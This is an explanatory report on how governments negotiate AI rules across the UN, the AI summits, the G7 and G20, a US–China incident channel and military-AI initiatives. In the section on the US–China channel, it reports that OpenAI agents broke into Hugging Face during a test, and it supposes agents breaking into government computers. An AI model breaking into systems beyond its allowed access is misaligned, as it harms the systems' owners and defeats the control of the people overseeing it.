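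Developing countries also wanted a share of the technology. Malawi's president, Lazarus Chakwera, complained in the 2024 debate that AI was giving some nations "unfair advantages over others". The UN is a good place to make that complaint, but a majority vote there cannot make the countries and companies that have chips and trained engineers share them. The G77 learned this when governments removed the $100 million target for an AI fund from the Compact.

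Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said in 2026 that a few technology companies were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. Brazil has nonetheless taken part in several efforts outside the UN. It signed the OECD principles in 2019 and the Bletchley declaration in 2023, belongs to the G20, and helped to found the Shanghai organisation. As long as none of these requires much, Brazil can easily take part in all of them, which gives it a say wherever governments end up making the rules.

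### The AI summits

The AI summits are a third forum, separate from the UN and the G7. A different country hosts each one and decides whom to invite, and governments choose whether to sign a declaration. Companies and researchers attend, but Natorski notes that the host governments led the preparations and only governments signed the final declarations.

| Summit | Governments behind the main text | Notable absence or refusal | Emphasis |
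|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia did not take part | Severe risks from frontier AI |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers from 27 countries and the EU | China did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 60 signatories | The United States and Britain refused | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | None among the leading AI powers | Access to AI and its benefits |

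Britain invited both the United States and China to the Bletchley summit, and both signed its text on catastrophic risk. The G7 could not offer a text signed by both. But Britain kept the group small. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories, and Brazil and Chile the only ones from Latin America.

In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to one declaration, and a larger group of ministers agreed to another. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, separately promised to publish frontier safety frameworks and set limits beyond which they would not develop or release a model. The G7's Hiroshima code had no provision for such limits.

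More governments signed later declarations, which said less about severe risks. China, India, Brazil, the EU and the African Union's executive supported the Paris statement. Britain, which had started the summits, refused to sign it, as did the United States. Natorski attributes both refusals to the statement's references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the British government said at the time that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

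The United States and Britain returned as signatories to the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that his government still rejected global governance of AI. The American signature is therefore weak evidence of whether the United States would accept rules on frontier models.

The summits have both helped and competed with the older bodies. The Bletchley summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the UN's Scientific Panel has drawn on. But the Global Digital Compact's negotiators dropped a plan for the UN to promote the summits' safety standards. China announced its own governance initiative two weeks before Bletchley, and Natorski notes that observers saw it as a response to Western-led efforts.

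### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The most quoted figures on who takes part in AI governance come from the UN's High-level Advisory Body. In its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, it looked at seven initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118 to none. The seven initiatives were:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
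- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024)
- the drafting of the Council of Europe's convention (2022–2024).

The experts counted a country if its government had endorsed the text or, for the convention, had taken part in drafting it. They did not count a country just because the EU or the African Union had joined, and they excluded initiatives limited to one region.

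| UN regional group | Countries in none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 0 of 29 |

The first figure is less informative than it looks, because one of the seven texts was a statement by G7 ministers, so only the seven G7 countries could have been party to all of them. China, for example, signed the G20 and Bletchley texts but could not have been party to the G7 statement.

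The figure of 118 is more useful, but it measures participation, not influence. San Marino counts as included because it belongs to the Council of Europe, while Vietnam, with about 100 million people, counts as left out. A country that signed a finished declaration also counts the same as the country that drafted it.

The choice of initiatives also makes some countries look less active than they were. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. Latin American and Caribbean ministers met in Santiago in 2023 and Montevideo in 2024, and 17 countries joined a working group meant to lead to a regional AI council. These efforts gave governments a say in their own region's plans, but not in the rules for companies based in California or Beijing.

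Fewer countries would be left out today. By 2024, 75 countries had joined at least one of the seven initiatives. More than that signed in New Delhi, and Vietnam and Laos have joined the Hiroshima Friends Group. The newcomers have mostly joined large groups with few obligations, and they still have no place in the G7 or in direct talks between the United States and China.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

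Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, while other leaders were discussing AI at the UN. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American and Chinese announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

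If an AI agent built by an American company broke into Chinese government computers during a test, as OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, China might take it for an attack by the American state. A quick warning through such a channel could help avoid retaliation. At the same summit, the two countries also agreed to work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

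On 17 November, two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of serious incidents involving its models.

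The arrangement covers the two countries with almost all the frontier developers, which a G7 agreement could not do, but it leaves out the other countries that those developers' models might harm. For example, nothing announced in Washington would require either country to warn Australia if another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database.

### Britain's plan for a "Manchester Compact"

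Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in the summer of 2026, wants to use his country's G20 presidency in 2027 to reach a wider agreement. He presented Britain as an "honest broker" that September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four aims, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

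- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, will publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This might help governments that cannot test frontier models themselves, although the institute would still depend on companies for access to unreleased models.

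The G20 has advantages over both older forums. It includes the United States, China, Russia, India and Brazil, and it is small enough for leaders to negotiate with each other. The African Union is also a member, so African countries would have a collective voice. However, the G20 works by consensus, so an agreement that gave independent experts real power over American companies would need the support of a president who has just rejected any "globalist scheme".

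Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which draws on a Politico analysis, compares Burnham's plan to Gordon Brown's use of the G20 after the 2008 financial crisis. Brown persuaded governments to strengthen financial regulation when banks had failed in several countries and leaders agreed the crisis was urgent. Burnham has to persuade governments before most have suffered comparable damage from AI.

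Burnham also has no British AI law to offer as a model. His government wants an international agreement before it introduces one, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). By waiting, Britain could avoid passing a law that conflicts with other countries' rules. But if the G20 talks failed, it would still have no AI law.

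### Do several forums weaken each other?

Critics of having many forums worry that governments will repeat the same discussions and that small foreign ministries cannot follow them all. A government that dislikes the demands in one forum can move to another with weaker demands. Supporters usually reply that small groups can draft a text quickly and larger ones can then give it legitimacy.

In both kinds of forum, countries have discussed agreeing on responsible military use of AI, a broader question than autonomous weapons. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. More than 2,000 delegates attended, but the Dutch government had already negotiated the governments' joint text. South Korea, which hosted the second summit in 2024, consulted governments region by region and drafted a "Blueprint for Action".

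About 80 countries sent delegations to the REAIM meetings. The Netherlands and South Korea, both middle-sized countries, then took the subject to the General Assembly, where only two states voted against their resolution in December 2024. The idea they promoted had won the support of most of the world in less than two years. This is good evidence that work in a small forum can help an idea succeed in a large one, though success was easier here because the resolution did not ban anything.

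Some efforts also duplicated each other. In 2023 the United States launched its own political declaration on military AI while diplomats were still discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva. The number of countries endorsing the declaration grew from 47 to 58 by the end of 2024, and the United States set up three working groups to put it into practice. Following both processes must have been a burden for countries with few experts, but it did not prevent agreement on the resolution.

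Incident reporting has gone less well. Governments left out of the Compact the UN advisers' proposal for sharing information about AI incidents. By the end of 2026 the United States and China had agreed on a channel, G7 ministers had discussed coordination, and Britain wanted its Manchester Compact to include quick reporting by developers. These governments have not agreed on what counts as an incident. A company could end up reporting the same break-in three times under different definitions, while nobody told the country whose computers it affected.

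The Center on International Cooperation suggests that such separate efforts might eventually meet in the UN's processes. For incident reporting, governments could start with a definition agreed by the countries with frontier developers and open it to everyone at the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. The Netherlands and South Korea did something similar for military AI, but they wanted the UN to take up their work. The United States voted against the UN's Scientific Panel and may prefer to keep its arrangement with China separate.

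A single forum would not solve this problem. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly in one forum, where any participant can block a decision, and they still have no treaty.
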